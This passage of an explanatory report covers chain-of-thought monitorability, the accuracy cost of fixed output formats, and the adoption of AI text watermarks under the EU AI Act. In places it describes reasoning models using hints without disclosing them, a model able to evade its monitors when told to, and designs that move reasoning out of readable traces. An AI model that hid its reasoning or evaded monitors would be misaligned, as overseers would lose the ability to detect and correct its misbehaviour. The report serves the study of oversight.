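In its other sense, the monitorability tax is what a developer loses by not training the trace directly, such as shorter traces or sounder steps. Because strong training pressure on a trace can make it uninformative, OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure to its leading reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially safer, in which case developers who avoid it would also lose that safety benefit.

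These losses are hard to measure because a developer that holds back never trains the model it would need for comparison, but the effect of shortening traces has been measured. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, its average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated how much of the necessary reasoning each trace contained and how easily a person could follow it. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

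A developer that refused to shorten its traces would therefore have to generate almost three times as much reasoning text for a fairly small difference in the ratings. It's less clear what 0.3 points mean for safety, since shortening a trace could remove the sentence that mentions the cheating.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to make its traces informative again. They used the mutual-information reward from their earlier paper, this time with no reward for the task, and estimated it like this:

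1. The model writes several traces for the same question, each followed by an answer.
2. A program computes how probable each answer is after its own trace, and how probable it is on average after all the traces for that question.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, divided by the length of the answer.

If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% on average, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A trace that would fit any answer equally well gets no reward. A separate penalty limits changes in which answers follow a given trace, which penalizes the model for giving old words new private meanings. The reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict, so it doesn't reward the model for evading a particular monitor.

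The method recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the token savings. The average trace grew from 24 sentences to 35, still half its original length. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy on the mathematics test and on a broad knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

The trade-off was worse for the model whose traces had not been shortened. With the same settings, its traces grew 62%, from 71 sentences to 115. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 42% to 45%, which is within the margin of error. A developer may therefore need little extra text to repair a damaged trace but a lot to improve one that was already good.

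### When training makes traces easier to monitor

Xiong and colleagues examined reports that monitorability improves by itself early in reinforcement learning, as a "free gift". They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on different kinds of problems. They rewarded only correct answers and format. The table shows the two models' average gain in g-mean² over the untrained model and over the best early result.

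| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| all kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| all except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following problems, which require the model to obey explicit rules about its answer, improved monitorability most in the early phase. The early gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best result from that phase, which favours lucky fluctuations. But training on science lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

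Higher accuracy didn't reliably come with higher monitorability. Training only on instruction following made the DeepSeek model easier to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks. Training on the other subjects first and then on instruction following worked better. With the second stage, the best monitorability score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the DeepSeek model. Part of the difference may come from extra training, since the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800.

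Two of the results seem to contradict the view that monitoring requires little loss of performance. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the response limit in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while accuracy rose slightly. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning helps, but it varied the reasoning effort of finished models, not the limit during training. Both findings could hold if training with a generous limit makes a model ramble.

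Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions, although the argument from necessity predicts that hard problems make models think out loud. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a problem is too hard for the model, it uses the hint without explaining how. The model then doesn't need its trace to reach an answer, because the hint supplies one. Whether a hard task requires written reasoning therefore depends on whether the model has an easier way to get an answer, and cheating is often easier.

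Their analysis links the gains in monitorability to lower entropy. On medical questions, the DeepSeek model's monitorability and entropy had a correlation of −0.82 during training. If the link is causal, developers who want both readable reasoning and watermarks face a conflict, because the training that makes traces easier to monitor leaves less randomness for embedding a watermark.

The more monitorable models also attended more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning when writing the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. Most of their tests plant a hint in the prompt, so a model can score well by following the prompt closely, even if its trace has little to do with its answer. To check for this, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability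 scores for Qwen3-4B. For the DeepSeek model, they agreed on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

Developers can partly predict whether rewarding a trace directly will do harm by checking whether a trace that earns the reward can still describe the reasoning that leads to a high-scoring answer. DeepSeek's reward for using one language passes this test, since a model can describe any calculation in English. A reward for sound steps may even help, because sound steps tend to produce correct answers. A very strict length limit fails the test if the necessary working doesn't fit. When researchers trained models with rewards of each kind on two tasks, monitorability collapsed only where the rewards for the trace and the answer conflicted. Models also had more trouble learning the conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage.

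### Astra and the limits of the evidence

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases when told to change the style of their reasoning traces, for example by writing only in lowercase. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Longer reasoning further reduced the models' control over their traces, and so did reinforcement learning on one small model.

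The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 60.9% on controllability, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra's monitorability was lower than its predecessor's at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop.

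In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade them, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules overall. The ability to evade a monitor makes a trace that shows no misbehaviour weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't show that a model will use that ability.

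Forkast attributes the less legible traces to recurrent depth, a design in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This design weakens the premise of the argument from necessity. If the 60-layer model could run its layers eight times per token, it could carry out 480 steps before writing anything. The 1,000-step calculation would then have to pass through the text only twice, instead of 16 times.

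*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, finds a similar trend with several causes. Better initial training and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without a reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over the trace, which qualifies the more hopeful result from March. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

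### Accuracy lost and computing spent

The performance penalties on the two sides of the dispute are closer than they look. The table lists some of the accuracy losses beside the penalties for keeping traces monitorable.

| What the developer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| trains one model to write solutions that a small verifier accepts | 20 points of accuracy on school mathematics |
| makes a finished model reason only in Chinese | 5.6 points of accuracy on 500 mathematics problems |
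| rewards traces for staying in one language | slightly lower accuracy on code, about the same on mathematics |
| makes shortened traces informative again | a fifth to about a quarter of the token savings, with no loss of accuracy on two tests |
| replaces a large model with a smaller one that thinks longer | more computing, or slightly lower accuracy for the same computing |

The 20-point loss is compatible with the finding that traces can be monitored with little loss of performance, because the models had to meet different requirements. The OpenAI prover had to do all its reasoning in a solution that a much weaker model could check. A monitored model can repeat itself, try dead ends and switch languages, provided the monitor can still predict the model's behavior. For example, a monitor can use a rambling trace that mentions a plan to cheat, even if the trace is barely legible.

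Some of the remaining difference comes only from whether the effect of longer traces is measured in accuracy or in money. A developer with a fixed computing budget loses accuracy when traces are longer, because it has to make fewer or smaller attempts at each problem, while one with computing to spare pays more instead.

The two sides disagree about reasoning without text. The small performance losses in the table come from models that still have to write to reason at length. If recurrent depth makes a model considerably more accurate, a developer that avoids it to keep traces informative gives up that accuracy, and extra training on the trace won't measure the loss.

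## What fixed formats do to accuracy

Auditors who check thousands of answers often want them in set fields, such as "reasoning", "source" and "answer" in JSON, so that software can find and compare the parts. Requiring a fixed format can affect the accuracy of answers as well as their appearance, depending on how the developer enforces the format and where the model does its reasoning.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

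The simplest method is to ask for the format in the prompt. The model may still leave out a bracket or add a sentence before the JSON, and the program that reads the answer then fails.

Constrained decoding prevents such errors. As the model writes, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to valid text, and the sampler blocks all the others. If a field must hold a whole number, for instance, the sampler accepts only digits until the field ends. The output is always valid unless the model reaches its length limit before closing the last bracket.

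Developers who enforce a format by blocking tokens usually request it in the prompt too, because blocking alone can make the model continue a text that it would hardly ever have begun. If the prompt never mentions JSON, the model may give an opening brace a probability of 1%, because "The answer is" would be a more natural start, but the sampler writes the brace anyway.

### Newark instead of New York

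Suppose a form asks where two companies signed a contract, and accepts only one-word city names. The model begins its answer with "New" 90% of the time and "Paris" 10%. After "New" it writes "York" 90% of the time, which breaks the rule, and "ark" 10% of the time, which makes "Newark". The probabilities are:

| Answer | Without the form | Valid answers in their original proportions | With blocking |
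|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 81% | – | – |
| Newark | 9% | 47% | 90% |
| Paris | 10% | 53% | 10% |

Blocking favours Newark because it works one token at a time. Both "New" and "Paris" can begin a valid answer, so the sampler doesn't change their probabilities. It blocks "York" only after the model has written "New", when "ark" is the only valid continuation.

Valid answers have a combined probability of 19%, so any sampler that writes only valid answers must have a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.19, or 1.66 nats, from the model's own distribution. A sampler that keeps Newark and Paris in their original proportions achieves this minimum. Blocking adds no divergence at the first token, but it adds −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, at the second token whenever the first was "New". Its average divergence is therefore 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07 nats. The format requires 1.66 of these, and blocking adds the other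 0.41.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the costs of the individual steps always add up in this way, and that each step makes the smallest change that gives a valid next token. The total cost can still be larger than necessary, because blocking ignores how likely the model is to finish validly after each token.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to correct this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. A grammar is the set of rules that defines a valid text, and a grammar-aligned sampler produces valid texts in the same proportions as the unconstrained model. The sampler multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would complete a valid text after that token. "New" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "Paris" gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives the 47% and 53% in the table. *Attention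 Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that ordinary blocking gives the right probabilities at a position only if the chance of a valid completion is the same for every permitted token.

The bias can be large. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a format that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. When output that broke the format was blocked, just 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and then had to write 00000.

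Nobody can compute the chance of a valid ending exactly for realistic formats, because it depends on every possible continuation. A developer could let the model write freely and discard invalid answers, which would take about five attempts in the city example but far too many for a long form. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead uses earlier samples to adjust later ones. After writing "Newark", it records that 90% of the continuations after "New" were invalid, and gives "New" less weight next time.

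They tested ASAp with the model Mistral-7B, mostly on small programming problems. It usually came closer to the right proportions than blocking did, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. It raised accuracy on some problems and lowered it on others. On one problem, 1,588 of the 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under blocking. On another, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under blocking, because blocking happened to favour the model's most likely answer.

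### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested whether formats make models reason worse. They gave five models school mathematics problems, a task of joining the last letters of several names, and a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in prose, in JSON with fields that the prompt prescribed, or in "JSON mode", a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The scores on school mathematics, in percent, were:

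| Model | Prose | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally reduce reasoning ability more. The table supports this only loosely. LLaMA did better in JSON mode than when simply asked for JSON, and some of the worst scores have simpler explanations. On the last-letter task in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning and scored 2% instead of 57%. On the mathematics problems, 60% of Claude's JSON answers contained errors that stopped software from reading them. When the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing fields, Claude scored 87%.

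Fixed formats also helped on some tasks. Gemini scored about 42% in prose and 85% in JSON mode when choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented selection mistakes.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. He reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA-3-8B and found slightly higher scores with constrained decoding than without it: 78% against 77% on mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects.

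Kurt blamed the original results on poor prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. He also objected that Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the answers. When he reanalysed one set of their recorded prose answers, the same answers scored 35% when extracted with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a looser set of patterns.

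Kurt's reply suggests that the near-zero scores came from faults in the experiment, but it doesn't establish that formats improve reasoning. The 4-point lead on last letters is six questions out of 150, which could easily be chance. On that task, Kurt used the same JSON prompt with and without blocking, so he measured the effect of blocking. Tam and colleagues had compared JSON with prose. Kurt's format also put the reasoning field first.

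Tam and colleagues' own results for a newer OpenAI setting, which enforces the exact fields, also point to a small effect. When GPT-4o-mini switched from prose to this setting, its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on mathematics and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on the last-letters task.

### Newer models, and where the loss comes from

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the request and the blocking separately. It tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in free prose, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

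| Model | Accuracy in free prose | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on average. Their mean score was 61.5% in free prose, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and raised the share of valid answers from 56% to 92%. Most of the loss came from requesting the format, so even a perfect grammar-aligned sampler could recover only a small part of it.

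Fixed formats probably reduce accuracy because models write out less reasoning when they fill in a form. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the prose answers to the same questions, and the median formatted answer was 162 tokens shorter. Answers turned from right to wrong most often where their length had changed most.

GPT-5.4-nano is an exception, because it did well until the software enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score rose by 2 points with JSON enforced but fell by 59 with XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON. They can't say why the newer commercial models resist the loss, since the companies don't publish their training methods.

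Fixed formats can also lower the quality of prose. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, quality scores assigned by another language model fell by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before scoring made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse.

### A field for every step

Auditors may want the reasoning itself divided into fields, so that software can compare one step across many answers. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a form of this kind on 100 difficult competition mathematics problems. It had fields for an understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. As a control, Fan requested the same content in prose. The average scores, in percent, were:

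| Model | Simple request to think step by step | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |

Fan requested the format without blocking any tokens, so the kind of distortion in the city example can't explain the losses. Most of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. Nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 it scored 84%. A developer can therefore avoid most of Haiku's loss by paying for more output tokens. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and the higher limit raised its score by only about 2 points.

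In a separate set of runs, simpler forms did not lower Haiku's accuracy. It scored 86% without a form, 90% with one free-text reasoning field before the answer, 86% with a list of steps, and 55% with the full form. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model, since their forms had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Removing the reasoning field can greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-4o scored 59% with the field and 17% with only an answer field.

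Sonnet's immunity is less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the full-form test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the matching earlier run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. But Sonnet's scores without the form and with simpler forms stayed the same, so whatever changed made the full form much more harmful to accuracy.

The strongest model Fan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition without the form and 91.0% with it. This seven-problem difference could be chance. With both the form and extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it starts its answer, it solved 94.7%. Fan argues that filling in the form competes with solving the problem, and that this matters only when the problem is close to the limit of what the model can do.

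### Reasoning first, format afterwards

Theory also gives a reason why answer-only formats do so much harm. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider a format that permits only a fixed list of answers, such as "yes" and "no". A model restricted to this format gets the same small number of passes through its layers however large the problem is. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can determine, for every map of one-way streets, whether a driver can get from one given place to another. A suitable model can solve the problem if the format lets it write out its reasoning first. The proof is about what models can do in principle, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

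Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely and starts blocking tokens only when the model writes a marker that opens the formatted part. When the model closes that part, the blocking stops. They tested it on school mathematics problems that require a formula as the answer. These are the scores, in percent, for three of the nine models:

| Model | Blocking throughout | Free reasoning without blocking | CRANE |
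|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE scored highest on all nine. It beat free reasoning partly because it produced fewer unusable formulas. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 18% of formulas broke the notation rules with free reasoning, compared with 6% with CRANE. Enforcing a format can therefore raise accuracy when a program has to read the result. However, the reasoning makes CRANE's answers longer. They averaged 159 tokens for this model, compared with 27 when blocking applied throughout.

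Another remedy is to let the model answer in prose and then put the answer into the format in a second pass. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Using two passes roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model think before a single formatted answer gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly worsened accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons. Thinking first also did not repair the damage to prose.

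Reddy and colleagues have the model write a free draft before constrained decoding. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. With constrained decoding alone, it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1. After writing a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. They attribute this to lower distortion, since a model that has already worked out its answer is more likely to write the required brackets and field names unprompted. The draft also gives the model room to calculate, which could explain much of the gain by itself.

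Developers can also train a model to suit the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 9.8 points under constrained decoding across three tasks and three model sizes. The training adds no computation when the model answers.

Most of these remedies recover accuracy by moving the reasoning out of the form, which may not suit the auditor. If a second pass divides a finished solution into numbered steps, those steps may not be the ones that led to the answer. The same is true of the translated solutions in prover-verifier games. Auditors can keep the original draft alongside the form, or use a single free-text field for reasoning before the answer. That field caused no measurable loss of accuracy in any of Fan's four models, but software can't compare its contents step by step.

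A form that requires a source can also make a model cite a document that doesn't support its claim. Suppose none of the documents the model has read supports a claim. Writing freely, the model would put "none" in 95% of cases, cite document 3 in 4% and cite document 7 in 1%. If the form accepts only document numbers, the model will cite document 3 in 80% of cases and document 7 in the other 20%. The form accepts the citation, and an auditor who doesn't open the document will take it as evidence. Adding "none" to the permitted values lets the model report that it has no source in 95% of cases, as it would without the form.

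## Whether the cost holds back adoption

The size of the performance loss can't fully explain what developers adopt. Developers sell fixed output formats as a feature, although enforcing one lowered the average accuracy of the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested by nearly 6 points. OpenAI had a text watermark for years without releasing it, although a text watermark caused an average loss of at most 0.2 points in Meta's benchmarks. Customers accept the larger loss from a fixed format because their software needs the format, and they can switch it off when they don't need it.

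Adoption may be slow because auditability makes products worse. It may instead be slow because developers fear losing users to rivals, users don't want anyone to identify their text as AI-written, detection is weak, and few customers ask for auditability. A law that binds every competitor helps distinguish these explanations, because it reduces the fear of losing users to rivals that don't watermark but doesn't change how a watermark affects quality.

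### The watermark OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text. According to passages quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years and could have released it about a year earlier. Employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

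Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI thought the watermark made ChatGPT worse. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* says that people couldn't notice the pattern and that it therefore didn't affect quality. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark result, because a watermark can go unnoticed and still cause a few wrong answers. The article also says that the tool was 99.9% effective according to internal documents, but that figure means little without the length of the texts and the false-positive rate.

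OpenAI had evidence that users might object to watermarking. Software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal on surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

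People who use ChatGPT less are still users. If everyone used it equally and 30% of users cut back by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%, or by 15% if they cut back by half. People also don't always do what they say in surveys. But even a 6% fall would probably worry a company more than a loss of quality too small for its users to notice.

The survey result doesn't show why those users would cut back. Some may have expected worse answers, but the fear of false accusations suggests that many had a different concern. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 university essays written without AI.

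Publicly, OpenAI cited weaknesses in detection and concerns about fairness. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the detector could handle paraphrasing but performed poorly on text that had been translated, rewritten by another model, or altered by inserting special characters between words and then removing them. OpenAI said this made the detector "trivial" to bypass. It also worried that the tool could unfairly affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers. An update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says the company prioritized marking images and audio, which it described as widely considered riskier.

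A company might rather give these reasons than admit that it feared losing customers. It would have had less motive to hide a quality problem, because protecting users from worse answers is a respectable reason for delay.

### What Google and OpenAI marked before the law applied

Neither fear of quality loss nor fear of rivals stopped Google from marking its AI outputs. Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024, before the EU's marking duty applied and while ChatGPT's text had no mark. By August 2026, the Australian technology magazine Information Age had reported that Google used SynthID in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

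OpenAI was quicker to mark images than text. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began attaching signed provenance data to images in 2024. Rijo reports that it added SynthID's invisible watermark to images in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says it had added the watermark to audio by the end of July.

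OpenAI began watermarking images before it released a text watermark, even though an invisible image watermark changes the picture, too slightly for people to see, while the text watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Concern about quality alone can't easily explain that order. Weak detection explains it better, since OpenAI said text needed separate treatment because people can so easily rewrite, translate or edit it. Demand may also be a reason. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, supports marking fake recordings of politicians and cloned voices that authorise payments, but is much more doubtful about marking text.

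### The law and the code

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) attributes this four-month transition to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

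The legal standard that a provider's method must meet takes into account "the costs of implementation" and the state of the art, so a provider whose watermark seriously harmed its product would have grounds to argue for a weaker one. The article also exempts systems to the extent that they only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it makes compliance easier to prove. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures as evidence of compliance. A company that chooses another method must show that the method is adequate, and market surveillance authorities will assess each case.

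About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November. These totals overstate how many companies promised to mark what their models generate. One section covers organisations that use AI systems and must label deepfakes and some published text. Only 103 had signed the other section, which is for providers. Those 103 include Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and makers of detection tools, but also Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

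ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, says the code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. However, a distortion-free watermark does not, on average, harm short answers more than long ones. The threshold makes more sense as a response to the difficulty of detection in short texts, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of 200-token psychology passages.

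### What changed by the December deadline

The timing of the rollouts suggests that the AI Act prompted them. Anthropic said in August that it was introducing its watermark to comply with the Act, and OpenAI gave the same reason in October. Mistral published its Keyrings watermark on 2 December, the day the transition period ended.

Anthropic also added text watermarks to older models during the transition. A version of its help page written before 10 November appears to show no text watermark for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for every model on the page.

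Anthropic's case helps show whether cost holds back adoption, because its method was not new. Google DeepMind had published SynthID-Text in 2024, with evidence that users didn't rate watermarked answers lower. Anthropic could have adopted it at any time in the next two years, and the legal duty is what changed in the summer of 2026.

These companies complied and stayed in the European market, so any loss of quality from watermarking was small enough for them to accept. The loss may still have been moderate, because a company facing a large fine would accept that much to avoid it. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell how strictly regulators would enforce the rule or how many smaller providers had missed the deadline.

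### One law, two rollouts

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same code and interpreted their commercial interests differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | marks text worldwide | marks eligible text in the EU |
| API customers | receive marked text | can switch the mark on for certain models |
| Stated reason | no durable way to limit marking by region | room to learn from use and feedback |
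| Access to the detector | regulators, media, researchers, educational organisations and some others, on application | approved researchers and expert organisations |

United Nations University stresses that Anthropic chose to apply marking worldwide and isn't legally required to do so. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't switch the watermark off. Anthropic announced the change on a help page rather than as a product launch, which the firm takes as a sign that the company sees it as compliance rather than a feature.

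OpenAI wrote that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that the company hasn't said whether it ever will. API customers can choose whether to use watermarking based on their own transparency obligations. This matters because the EU's duty falls on the provider of an AI system, which may be the company that built a product on OpenAI's model.

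Both developers report no meaningful loss of quality, so their test results don't explain the difference. OpenAI confines its watermark to places where the law requires it, which fits a fear of rivals, since ChatGPT can still offer unmarked text in most of the world. But a company that privately expected a loss of quality would have made the same choice. The choice is therefore evidence that OpenAI sees some disadvantage in marking text, but it doesn't show which one.

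Anthropic's choice shows only that the company would rather watermark everyone's text than delay its models or leave Europe. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches. If it finds a reliable way to limit the watermark to the EU, its decision whether to use that method will show more about how serious it considers the watermark's drawbacks.

### Objections from users

Some objections are about quality. Gruber's criticism of Anthropic in August was the best known, and ArentFox Schiff repeats his point about synonyms. The firm also says that the watermark makes the model favour one group of words, which is true of green-list watermarks but not necessarily of SynthID-Text.

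Other people worry about what readers will conclude. Bologa gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research in her second language and then asks a model to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, so a detector would flag it, and an employer might conclude she hadn't done the work. The EU's exemption for standard editing doesn't protect her if the provider marks everything the model writes.

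Such suspicion can lead to a backlash, as it did for the novelist Olga Tokarczuk after she said she had asked a chatbot how to develop an idea. She later explained that she used AI only for research. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI generated it. This gives marketing departments a reason to avoid marked text, even when it is good.

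Ball complains that most people can't benefit from watermarks because ordinary readers can't use the detectors. This restriction also protects people who write with AI. A watermarked cover letter doesn't harm its author if the recruiter has no detector. If providers open their detectors to everyone, watermarks will become more useful to readers, but the risk to writers will also increase.

All of this is opinion, with no data on how many people stopped using a marked product. Usage figures would also need careful interpretation. Keyvan thinks models' prose had already become much worse as developers concentrated on writing code, so a writer who cancelled a subscription in August might have been reacting to that decline.

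### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models strengthen the fear of rivals without watermarks. Anyone can run these models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT work in the sampler, the code that picks each word, which is separate from the weights. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the sampler, so they can pick words with ordinary random numbers and leave no watermark.

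The European Commission says that companies offering AI systems for free can also sign the code. A developer that publishes only a model, not a finished system, has no marking duty under Article 50(2), but can sign to help companies that build on its model. Meta and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, have signed the providers' section. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the November list. They may still comply with the law by other means, and China has its own rule requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text.

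Willison concluded in 2024 that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could choose a model without a watermark. An older, more moderate guide from the research institute Brookings predicted that watermarks would mainly cover the output of popular models and be of little use where the stakes are high, but could still identify most AI-generated content by making evasion harder.

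The two views differ over how much effort people will make to avoid a watermark. A student who copies an answer from ChatGPT may not install another model to avoid one, but someone running a disinformation campaign probably will. As open models approach the quality of commercial ones, users give up less by switching, and a commercial provider risks losing more of them by marking its text.

### Who gains from a watermark

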